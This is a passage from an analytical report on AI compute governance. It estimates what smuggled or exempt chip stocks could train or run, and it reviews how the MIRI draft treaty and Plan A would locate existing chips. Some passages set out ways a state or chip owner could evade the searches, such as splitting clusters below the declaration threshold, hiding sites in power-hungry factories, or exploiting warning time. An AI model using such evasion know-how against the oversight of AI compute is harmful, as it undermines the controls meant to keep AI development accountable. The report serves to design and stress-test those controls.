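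The critic who had set out the argument conceded that chip export controls probably do matter, and that Chinese developers could not rent computing power abroad as easily as he had assumed. He still thought that equipment controls whose effects begin in 2030 would be irrelevant to anyone who expects dangerous AI by then.

The growth figures strengthen Grunewald's case on exports. If the world's computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, chips not yet sold will provide 62% of it in one year and 85% in two. A regime that controls new chips would therefore cover most of the world's computing power within a year, even without finding any old chips.

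If an existing cluster is large enough to produce a dangerous model, controls on new chips come too late to prevent that. Grunewald estimates that export rules tightened in December 2026 would begin to affect Chinese models around the end of 2028, and that until then Chinese developers could rely largely on the chips they already have.

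## Calculations: what an uncontrolled stock can train and run

Anyone who holds uncontrolled chips can use them to train new AI models or run existing ones. The main limit on training is the number of operations the chips can perform. The first limit on running a large model is memory, so a stock too small or too scattered to train a leading model may still be able to run one.

### How long a training run takes

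The time needed to train a model is

T = C ÷ (N × P × u),

where C is the total FLOP the training requires, N is the number of chips, P is the peak speed of each chip and u is utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. At 50% utilization, 16 H100s perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶, so they need 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach 10²² FLOP.

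Scher and colleagues use these assumptions in their draft treaty for MIRI and call them "realistic but optimistic". The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. Their figures, with units converted, show how quickly clusters of different sizes would reach these thresholds.

| Cluster (H100e) | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
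|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years |

The table helps explain why the draft exempts sets of up to 16 H100e. Their owners could reach the monitoring threshold in a week but would need two years to reach the ban threshold.

Many real clusters would be slower. The A100 cannot do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so its owner would have to train in 16-bit, at half the speed that its H100e rating implies. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization, all the times in the table would be 2.5 times as long.

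### What the smuggled chips could train

A single cluster of all the chips smuggled into China (660,000 H100e at Epoch AI's median) would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 1.8 days. The run would take four days at the low end of Epoch AI's interval (290,000 H100e) and about 18 hours at the high end (1.6 million). The uncertainty about how many chips were smuggled therefore matters little for what such a cluster could train.

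A cluster that large would be hard to hide. If it used H100s, the chips alone would draw about 460 megawatts. The largest AI supercomputer as of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

A secret project would more plausibly use a small part of the stock. One percent, or 6,600 H100e, would need about 177 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate clusters of about 10,000 H100e, but this one would be smaller.

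These times can be compared with the compute used to train actual models. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, often publish enough information to calculate this compute. Training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter used to process that token. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues give the same total for DeepSeek-V3, another Chinese model, and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

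Figures for closed models are less certain. Epoch AI estimates that training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but labels the figure speculative. The largest training run known to Epoch is xAI's Grok 4, also from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Model | Training FLOP | 1,000 H100e | 6,600 H100e | 660,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 35 days | 5.3 days | 1.3 hours |
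| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 58 days | 8.9 days | 2.1 hours |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 4.8 years | 266 days | 2.7 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 16 years | 2.4 years | 8.9 days |

One percent of the smuggled chips could thus repeat the final training run of a strong 2025 open-weight model in about a week. The developer would also need computing power for experiments and failed runs, which these totals leave out.

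Matching the newest closed models would be much harder. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest training run of late 2026 used ten times as much computing power as Grok 4's, the 6,600 H100e cluster would need 24 years to repeat it, and the entire smuggled stock about three months.

But the largest training run does not always produce the best model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5's pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the trend of earlier GPT models, but OpenAI broke with that trend. A holder with limited computing power may therefore lag less in model ability than in FLOP.

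### Why scattered chips do far worse

The formula assumes that all the chips work together efficiently. In a typical training run, groups of chips process different parts of the data and calculate how the model's parameters should change. They then combine their results before starting the next step, so a slow connection holds up every chip.

For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one full set of changes to the parameters is about 2 terabytes (TB). Sending it over a link of 25 gigabits per second takes almost 11 minutes. The MIRI draft treats separate machines as one cluster if the link between them is faster than 25 gigabits per second, and internet connections outside data centers are slower than that. If a run required 100,000 such exchanges, the chips would spend two years waiting for data.

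Memory also limits what small sites can train. Common training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, because they store a proposed change to each parameter and several running averages along with the model. A trillion-parameter model would need 16 TB, the combined memory of 200 H100s. A site with 16 H100s could train a model of only about 80 billion parameters. To train anything larger, the operator would have to split the model itself across sites, which requires even more communication.

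Developers can reduce the traffic by compressing the changes or by letting each site work longer between exchanges, but so far they have done this only at a modest scale. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post defending Plan A, the largest successful decentralized run used AI chips and reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. If Grok 4 is the comparison, the run used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half of the MIRI draft's limit.

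That record may understate what is possible, since companies with large data centers have had little reason to spread training across several locations. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* predicts that electricity shortages may push companies to do so. A secret project could copy their methods, but hundreds of small hidden sites would still have much poorer connections than a few large ones.

### Modifying a published model

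A holder can avoid most of the computation needed for training by starting with a model that someone else has released. Scher and colleagues write that, as of mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released many of them. They consider it infeasible to stop people from using these models, but think a treaty could prevent large modifications. Their draft therefore sets a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the further training of a finished model.

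The exemption for small sets of chips could let an owner break the post-training limit without having to declare anything. Sixteen H100e, which fall under the exemption, would reach the limit of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days.

Some useful changes take far less time. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes adapting Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, by training a small number of added parameters. In 12 hours, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics contest rose from 43.3% to 76.7%. This shows that post-training can change a very large model quickly, though the gain may not carry over to other skills.

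### The memory needed to run a large model

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, in November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). On some tasks it is close to the best closed models. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (问舟, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, 2026). The gap is larger in hacking, where Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight model trails the closed frontier by six to seven months.

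K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 TB at 16 bits each, or about 1.4 TB at 4 bits. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 TB of memory, slightly too little for even the 4-bit version. Eighteen could hold it, but would have almost no memory left for the computation. Three standard servers with eight H100s each have 1.92 TB, which is enough to run the model at 4 bits.

According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for the earlier K3, which is the same size. A larger group of chips can serve more users and serve them faster, but is not needed to fit the model in memory.

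Based on LMSYS's figures for K3, each request also takes up about 1.7 gigabytes of memory regardless of its length, plus 27 kilobytes for every token held in context. A request with 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, needs about 4.4 gigabytes. After loading the parameters, three H100 servers could handle about 100 of these requests at once.

Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled stock is 466,000 chips. If each chip has at least 80 gigabytes of memory, like an H100, and each copy of K3.1 Pro runs on 24 chips, the stock could run about 19,000 copies and serve about two million long requests at once. With 64 chips per copy, it could run about 7,300 copies.

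The chips would probably be fast enough to serve the two million requests at once. To generate 50 tokens per second for each request, every chip would have to produce about 200 tokens per second. LMSYS reports 2,633 tokens per second per chip for K3 on Nvidia's newer GB300, which has about 2.5 times the rated speed of an H100. Older chips would be less efficient, partly because the H100 cannot calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, but they would need less than a tenth of the GB300's reported rate.

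Scattering the chips hardly reduces the number of copies of a model they can run, because the copies work independently. A thousand hidden sites with three servers each could run as many copies as one data center with 3,000 servers. This makes running models much harder to prevent than training them.

### A speed limit does not cap memory

The MIRI draft's exemption depends on a chip's speed, so it allows some owners far more memory than others. Sixteen H200s have the same rated speed as 16 H100s but about 2.26 TB of memory, enough to run K3.1 Pro. The gap is larger for the H20. Each one counts as only about 0.15 H100e, so an owner could keep 107 of them without declaring them. At 96 GB each, they would have about 10 TB of memory, or seven times the size of K3.1 Pro's parameters. A second limit, on total memory, would close this gap.

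Chinese buyers also lawfully acquired about 1.5 million H20s, enough to run some 62,000 copies of K3.1 Pro at 24 chips each. That is three times as many as the smuggled chips could run, although the H20s together have only a third of the smuggled stock's rated speed.

Less capable models need much less hardware. At 4 bits per parameter, gpt-oss-120B takes up about 60 gigabytes and fits on one H100, so a memory limit would have to be very low to stop people from running it.

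### How fast algorithms improve

One estimate is that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. More recent estimates give factors from 2.5 to eight.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models and tests on one scale of ability. It estimates how much more capable models become each year at a fixed amount of computing power (Δb), and how much ability rises with computing power (k). The central estimates of the yearly efficiency gain match

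a = e^(Δb ÷ k).

With k measured from Meta's LLaMA models, Δb is 0.30 and k is 0.18, which gives a gain of about fivefold. With LLaMA 2, Δb is 0.26 and k is 0.20, which gives about fourfold. The 95% intervals are wide, at two- to tenfold for LLaMA and one- to tenfold for LLaMA 2. A second approach, which tries to measure the quality of the algorithms themselves, gives eightfold with LLaMA and fourfold with LLaMA 2.

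The results depend heavily on k. If extra computing power contributes less to ability than assumed, better algorithms must explain more of the progress. According to the paper, some of the apparent gain may also come from computing that the training totals omit, such as that used to generate artificial training data. A holder with few chips might have to do without such data or get it from a published model.

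Moonshot reports that K3 turns computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, released a year earlier, according to SemiAnalysis. This estimate is narrower because it comes from one company and covers one pair of models, but it does not depend on comparing developers with different data and methods.

### Do small holders benefit as much?

Small holders may gain less from new algorithms than large developers do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested innovations at different scales and found that some help much more in large runs. An earlier estimate put the total efficiency gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, or about 2.7-fold a year. The paper finds that the gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP could be only 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year, which is less than the 32-fold hardware improvement expected from Moore's law over the same period.

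However, 10¹⁶ FLOP is a tiny amount of training. Sixteen H100s could do it in less than a second, and they could do a million times as much in a week. The paper's slow rate therefore doesn't apply directly to anyone with a cluster worth controlling. It is still unclear how much the rate differs between, say, 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also raises the possibility that the rate varies with scale but lacked the data to test it, so its estimates assume one rate at every scale.

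Progress has also been uneven. At the scale of 2023 models, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) to a single change, the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, which most language models now use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. Anyone training a model today already has both improvements. Further gains depend on new ideas, which may not arrive at a steady rate.

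In the debate over Plan A, one reader worried that a secret project might find a radically better design and need far fewer chips. Someone on Plan A's side replied that such sudden advances seem to have been rare among groups with much less computing power than the leading developers. That partly eases the worry about secret discoveries, but a small holder can also copy what large developers publish. Moonshot, for example, has described K3's design in detail.

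### Projecting the effective floor

If algorithms become a times as efficient each year, the effective floor is

E(t) = S₀ · s(t) · aᵗ,

where S₀ · s(t) is the uncontrolled stock that still works after t years. The table shows E(t) as a multiple of the starting stock, using the failure rate from Meta's Llama 3 run.

| Yearly efficiency gain | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
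| None | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 1.35-fold (tiny runs) | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 2.5-fold (K2 to K3) | 2.2 | 11 | 56 |
| Fourfold | 3.6 | 46 | 590 |
| Eightfold | 7.2 | 370 | 19,000 |

The effective floor rises in every row except the first. At a fourfold yearly gain, the 6,600 H100e cluster that now needs 177 days to train a 10²⁶ FLOP model could, three years from now, train an equally capable one in about four days, even after losing the chips that fail in that time. A set that began with 16 H100e could then train a model as capable as a current 10²⁴ FLOP model in 16 days instead of two years. The five-year figures are much less reliable because a small error in the yearly rate compounds.

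Chip failures would matter more if most chips wore out at around the same age. With an average life of five years and Epoch AI's standard deviation of 1.5 years, the effective floor would rise for about six years if algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient each year, and for about seven and a half years if they became four times as efficient. After that, the floor would fall because chips would fail faster than algorithms improved.

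Algorithmic progress also makes very long training runs unattractive. Suppose the owner of 16 H100e wants to match today's 10²⁴ FLOP models, and algorithms improve fourfold a year. A run started now would take two years. If the owner waited nine months for better algorithms, the run would take another nine months and finish about six months sooner. Epoch AI uses similar reasoning to estimate the longest training run that makes sense.

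Even partial limits on research would make a large difference. If a treaty reduced the gain from fourfold to 1.35-fold a year, the floor would still rise, but after three years it would be less than twice its starting level instead of 46 times that level.

### Running models on the same chips

Better software also makes a finished model run faster. LMSYS began at 44 tokens per second when serving K3 to a single user. It raised this to about 113 by combining and rewriting small programs that run on the chips, and then to about 423 by having a smaller model predict several tokens ahead for K3 to check together.

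That is almost a tenfold gain without a new version of K3, but a large uncontrolled stock would gain less. The guessing technique helps less when a server has many users, and some of the new programs came from Nvidia, which might not support an unauthorized holder of older chips.

Prices suggest that the wider trend is also fast. Astral Codex Ten reports that the price per token of running AI falls about 40-fold a year, while the price of a given chip speed falls by 30%. Cheaper chips can explain only a small part of the fall in token prices. Lower profit margins may explain some of it, but much of the rest presumably comes from smaller models and better software, which holders of old chips can use too.

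### Phones, computers and gaming cards

Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take about 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, according to Astral Codex Ten. The post argues that a government could perhaps enlist that many devices, but not in secret.

Plan A describes growth in consumer hardware production as a risk. It proposes limiting sales through tradable permits, redesigning the chips so that they cannot train AI, or both, if production seems likely to reach about twice its current level. At current growth rates, Astral Codex Ten expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s.

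That test leaves out algorithmic progress, which could lower the required share of devices much sooner. If algorithms became 2.5 times more efficient each year, the effect would equal doubling the hardware about every nine months. After three years, a model equal to today's frontier would require 0.3–0.6% of current devices instead of 5–10%. Organizing millions of phones over home internet connections would still be very difficult, and a newer frontier model would need more devices. But regulators concerned with a fixed level of ability cannot judge the risk from hardware sales alone.

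Gaming cards are a more practical substitute for AI chips than phones are, and IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* notes that US export controls largely exempt them. By rated speed, about five of Nvidia's RTX 5090 cards equal one H100, and 75 reach the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100e. The draft also covers hardware that owners can repurpose for AI, so a larger collection in one building would have to be declared.

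Below that limit, gaming cards can already run capable models. Holding K3.1 Pro's parameters at 4 bits would take at least 44 RTX 5090s, and serving requests would take more. That many cards would be expensive but within the exemption. Two RTX 5090s have just enough memory for gpt-oss-120B, and three would leave room for long requests.

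## Treaty designs: finding chips that are already installed

A few dozen AI chips can run a strong published model, so governments enforcing an agreement that covers existing chips would have to look for small collections as well as large data centers. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 and the AI Futures Project's Plan A of July 2026 both describe in detail how they could do this. Under either design, governments would gather existing chips in data centers that foreign inspectors can monitor. No state has tried either one, so their figures are estimates.

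Inspectors would check that known data centers use their chips as declared and that nobody has a hidden data center or a large collection of chips scattered across many places. The search for hidden chips matters more for the floor, because even perfect monitoring of known sites would not find chips elsewhere.

### What the MIRI draft asks of chip owners

Article V of the draft covers every cluster above 16 H100e. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, such as running existing models, but only in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues would let data centers with more than 10,000 H100e stay in place if inspectors can secure them and install monitoring equipment. Clusters below 1,000 H100e would move to a smaller number of secure sites, and their owners could use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

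The draft would have members gather chips in one place because today's chips lack security features that would let a foreign government reliably monitor them remotely. Members therefore have to guard the chips or destroy them.

The drafters set the limit at 16 H100e partly because an owner of that many chips would need about two years to complete a training run large enough to be banned under the draft, and few private individuals own so much hardware. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. The drafters expect sites with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and think sites with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They would consider lowering the limit to 8 H100e if 16 proved too risky.

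Someone could also build a cluster from chips bought one at a time. The draft calls for members to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than 1 H100e, but it does not require a register of individual chips.

### Which methods work at which size

Scher and colleagues rate each search method for clusters of different sizes, with separate ratings for a country's own authorities and for other members checking on that country. In the table below, "strong" means very useful and "weak" means somewhat useful but unreliable. Sizes are in H100e.

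| Method | Country's own authorities | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Strong down to 16 | Strong down to 16 |
| Sales records | Strong down to 1,000, weak at 100 and 16 | Strong down to 16 |
| Inspections | Strong down to 100, weak at 16 | Strong down to 100, weak at 16 |
| Interviews and informants | Strong down to 100, weak at 16 | Weak at all sizes down to 16 |
| Satellites and aircraft | Strong down to 10,000, weak at 1,000 | Strong down to 10,000, weak at 1,000 |
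| Electricity use | Weak, and only from 10,000 up | Strong, but only from 10,000 up |
| Black market monitoring | Weak at 1,000, strong at 100 and 16 | Strong from 10,000 down to 16 |
| Sting operations | Strong at 100 and 16 | No use |
| Whistleblowers | Weak at all sizes down to 16 | Strong down to 16 |

The draft would also use firmware updates and payments to owners, mainly to find small clusters. It rates no method as useful for finding a single chip.

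Electricity use and satellite images can reveal only large sites, because small clusters draw little power. Ten thousand H100s draw 7 megawatts for the chips alone, while 100 draw 70 kilowatts. Sixteen draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. The largest sites need transmission lines visible even in public satellite images. An operator could bury the lines, but the digging would take a long time and be visible to satellites. It would be easier to hide a data center in a factory that already uses a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit every aluminum smelter.

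To find smaller clusters, investigators would collect several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Lenovo, then compare the buyers with the owners who had declared chips. Scher and colleagues expect that even secret government projects bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Investigators could also interview cooling technicians and hardware vendors, and watch the businesses that repair smuggled chips.

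Smuggled chips are the hardest to trace through sales records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 chips.

Using several methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three methods each had a 50% chance of finding a site, and their failures were unrelated, only one site in eight would go undetected. But reporting, domestic inspections and sting operations are all likely to fail when the government itself is hiding the chips. Other members would then rely on satellites, electricity data, sales records, intelligence and whistleblowers. Satellites and electricity data are little help for sites below 1,000 H100e, so most of the evidence on those sites would have to come from the other three sources.

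The smuggling cases show how hard it can be to find even large numbers of chips. US officials have investigated Megaspeed since 2024, but in December 2026 it was still unclear whether any of its chips were missing. Treaty inspectors would have stronger rights to enter buildings and question staff, but the dummy servers alleged in the Supermicro case suggest that inspectors would also need to switch servers on and test them, not just count racks.

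### The timetable

The draft's timetable starts with the largest clusters, which can reach the training limits within hours and are the easiest to see.

- Day 1: authorities begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100e. Inspectors go to the major data centers to stop anyone from removing chips.
- Day 10: authorities have located the clusters above 1,000 H100e.
- Day 100: they are monitoring those above 100 H100e. Owners of smaller covered clusters should also have declared them by now.
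- Year 2: authorities have registered the remaining clusters, down to 16 H100e.
- Never: single chips.

The schedule depends on work that Scher and colleagues want governments to do before the agreement begins: monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100e, training inspectors, and preparing buildings for the chips that will be moved.

A staged search also gives smaller owners time to hide their chips. An owner with 5,000 chips who expected a visit by day 10 could split them into 60 groups of about 80, which authorities might not find for two years. The scattered chips would be much worse for training, but each group could still run three copies of a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

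Algorithms would keep improving during those two years unless the draft's research ban worked. If their efficiency tripled each year, 1.8 H100e could do by the end of the second year what takes 16 H100e at the start. If it quadrupled each year, a single H100 could do the same work, and the timetable never covers single chips. If the ban slowed the gain to 1.35-fold a year, the work would still take about 9 H100e, and the limit would lose much less of its value.

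### How many clusters are there to find?

Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register most chips quickly, even though most clusters take longer. They assume cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, with many small clusters and a few large ones that hold much of the total. They fit this curve to the data in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which cover only a small part of the stock. Large public clusters are easier to find than small private ones, so the curve may underweight small clusters.

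A simplified calculation shows how much the shape of the curve matters. Suppose that all 20 million H100e in the world at the end of 2025 were in clusters ranging from 16 H100e to 1 million H100e. Each tenfold drop in cluster size brings five times as many clusters in the concentrated case and ten times as many in the dispersed case. The percentages show the share of the stock that authorities would have found by the end of each stage.

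| Stage | Clusters to find (concentrated) | Stock found (concentrated) | Clusters to find (dispersed) | Stock found (dispersed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: above 10,000 H100e | 210 | 78% | 180 | 42% |
| Day 10: 1,000 to 10,000 | 900 | 91% | 1,600 | 63% |
| Day 100: 100 to 1,000 | 4,500 | 97% | 16,000 | 83% |
| Year 2: 16 to 100 | 15,000 | 100% | 95,000 | 100% |

In either case, authorities would have about 200 sites to deal with on the first day. The last stage would take much more work and yield much less computing power. Authorities would have to track down 15,000 clusters to find the final 3% of the stock in the concentrated case, and 95,000 clusters to find the final 17% in the dispersed case.

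The concentrated case is probably closer to the truth, since five companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Even then, the draft would require members to move about 1.9 million H100e from clusters below 1,000 H100e to other buildings. At the H100's power rating, the chips alone would draw 1.3 gigawatts, more than Amazon's whole New Carlisle data center. Members would have to build that capacity first or leave many of the chips in guarded storage.

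### Plan A and the missing 1.5%

Plan A would also gather existing chips, but for a different purpose. The United States and China would allow AI development to continue under a shared limit on ability, so each needs to know that the other isn't secretly racing ahead. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says the two governments would take joint control of new chips, locate all existing ones, and put them all in secure data centers that each side can audit.

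Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects governments to locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most of these are in data centers too large to hide, and governments could trace the rest through customer records from Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC and others. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, write that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centers that owners could declare. They say the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

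At the end of 2025, the missing 1.5% would have been 300,000 H100e. The stock has since grown to a little over 40 million H100e, so 1.5% is now about 600,000. That is slightly less than Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. If that estimate is right and an agreement began today, governments would have to find some of the smuggled chips to reach 98.5%, even if every lawful owner declared all its chips.

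The target is easier to meet if the stock is more concentrated. In the concentrated case above, reaching 98.5% would require finding every cluster above about 50 H100e. If 99% of computing power is in large data centers, governments could reach the target without finding any small clusters.

### The estimate behind the 1.5%

The AI Futures Project estimates China's hidden chips by modeling a secret Chinese project, as described in a supplement to the scenario. A reader quotes the main result in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), a post by Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could have between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power when the deal started (80% interval). The estimate assumes that both governments act competently and counts only what China could acquire without giving the United States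 "unambiguous evidence of violation."

The 1.5% figure is the top of an 80% interval, which normally leaves a 10% chance of a higher figure, so it is a pessimistic estimate but not an upper limit. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by another of the scenario's authors, puts the median at about 0.5%. With today's stock, the median would be about 200,000 H100e and the interval 40,000 to 560,000.

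These percentages are shares of the world's computing power, whereas Alexander writes that at least 98.5% of China's own chips would be in audited sites. China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, so a project with 1.4% of the world total would have about 14% of China's. Even the median estimate would be about 5% of China's.

Estimates of the secret Chinese project's size also vary. The reader who quotes the supplement gives a median of 1.5 million H100e, which Larsen notes is before allowing for detection. In the scenario branch that includes the project, it has only about 500,000 H100e. Some of the difference may come from changes to the supplements, which were still being revised in September 2026, according to TIMEWELL's *AI 2040 forecast explained*.

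Larsen writes that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain. He thinks further work could improve the estimates a lot.

Smuggling estimates suggest that the range may be too low for an agreement that starts soon. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 480,000 H100e into China in 2025. A government that took over a similar flow for one year would have about 1.2% of today's world stock without hiding any lawfully owned chips. It could also buy chips that were already smuggled, or divert some of Huawei's output. But in the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e by the start of 2029, and the same 480,000 would be 0.24% of that. The range is therefore more plausible for the scenario's later deal than for one signed in 2026.

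### Why a secret project might need a decade

In Alexander's account, a secret project would need more than a decade to achieve an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development, and give its government a decisive advantage. The reason is that the project would have much less computing power than its open competitors. In the scenario, it has 500,000 H100e, compared with about 200 million worldwide, half of which developers use for research. The open projects therefore have 200 times as much computing power for research as the secret project has in total.

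Secret projects could copy published algorithms, and Plan A requires companies to publish almost all their research. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that 38% of the progress made under the deal would leak to secret projects in usable form. Tighter secrecy about algorithms could cut this to 7%, but then outside experts and the public would learn almost nothing about whether the new models were safe.

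The same post estimates about a 20% chance that a secret project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the other members to act. That is a large risk for a plan that supposedly gives a hidden project little chance for ten years. Both claims can be right, since a project could be larger than expected or find better algorithms. The post also notes that it's possible neither side will attempt a significant secret project.

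The estimate of a decade applies to a race for the most advanced AI, not to harms that require only a fixed level of ability. The reader who quoted the supplement made the related objection that 1.5 million H100e could already support more than a million brain-sized simulations, based on his estimate that running a human brain takes about a petaflop per second. His estimate is uncertain, and nobody knows how to write the software, but the objection would still apply even if the secret project had only a tiny share of the world total.

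Better algorithms could also weaken joint control. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one participant wanted the United States and China to place officials in each other's laboratories to slow research. Another replied that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it on hidden chips without the other knowing. Locating 98.5% of the chips might then not be enough.

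The search becomes more demanding as the stock of chips grows. To rule out a hidden project of 100,000 H100e, inspectors would have to account for 99.5% of the stock at the end of 2025, 99.75% of today's stock, and 99.95% of the 200 million H100e projected in the scenario by 2029.

### Warning time and broken agreements

Both designs give governments time to hide chips before the rules apply. Negotiations would probably take months or years, and the MIRI draft calls for states to track chips and prepare facilities during that period. A government that planned to cheat could use that time to move servers, alter records and choose who would know about the hidden chips. Plan A accounts for this in its estimate by assuming China has a year to prepare. The MIRI draft does not estimate how many chips a state could hide.

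Intelligence agencies could reduce the advantage by counting foreign chips well before talks begin, which they can do without the other side's consent. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that US agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power without foreign help. An early estimate would let negotiators challenge a declaration that was much too low. It would be less useful for small clusters, which satellites can't see.

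A successful search also helps only as long as the agreement lasts. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites an estimate by one of the scenario's authors that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years. At a constant rate, that would be a risk of almost 7% a year. If China left an agreement, every chip on its territory could return to the uncontrolled stock, including those inspectors had already found. China had about 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025 by ChinaTalk's estimate, several times as much as a secret project would be likely to hide.

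The MIRI draft would require a state leaving the treaty to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable its covered clusters during that time. A state that withdraws to build AI has little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons program despite sanctions. They suggest stronger options, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, or moving important data centers to third countries.

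Plan A takes the third-country idea further. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither country could easily defend its sites, so if the deal collapsed, each would have reason to destroy its chips rather than let the other side take them. Both sides would keep an agreed reserve of chips in storage. The plan mainly covers chips made after the deal, so governments would also need to decide what to do with older ones.

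### Company disclosures as a first step

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a reporting system that could start with chips already in use and would not require a treaty. Companies developing the most advanced AI would regularly report how much computing power they use for research, safety work and customers, and independent auditors would check the reports. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on AI research needs such reports, because a company could otherwise break the limit using chips that nobody monitors.

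*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how the accounts would work. Each company would keep a database recording the chip type and chip-hours used for every job. Auditors could compare the total with the hours the company's known chips could provide. For example, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the database showed 65 million, about a tenth of the chips' time would be idle or missing, and the auditors would ask for an explanation. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep errors to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

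For a company with 1 million H100e, an error of 6% could conceal 60,000 H100e working full time. The reports would therefore be useful for checking how a company divides its resources, but too imprecise to rule out a secret project. They also cover only the companies that take part, so a smuggler or a university with an undeclared cluster would not appear in any database.

The reports would still help a later treaty. Auditors would need to know how many chips each large company has, and a government could use the same counts for its first declaration. Dean and Larsen propose the disclosures as a stopgap. They estimate that a 15% cap on the share of computing power used to make AI more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Governments could use that time to put Plan A or MIRI's agreement in place.

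### How intrusive would the search be?

Several critics of Plan A compared its chip rules to an Orwellian dystopia or a global panopticon. Alexander replies on Astral Codex Ten that the rules resemble ordinary industrial regulation. They would require chip factories, buyers and data centers to register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips, and companies that train AI would publish basic facts about their work.

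Alexander compares this to the way the United States regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies register, submit to inspections and record sales to patients, yet a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14. The system is a nuisance for doctors and patients and sometimes contributes to shortages, but it has not led to general surveillance. He thinks chips would be easier to regulate than drugs because fewer and larger companies make them. He expects the rules to raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent.

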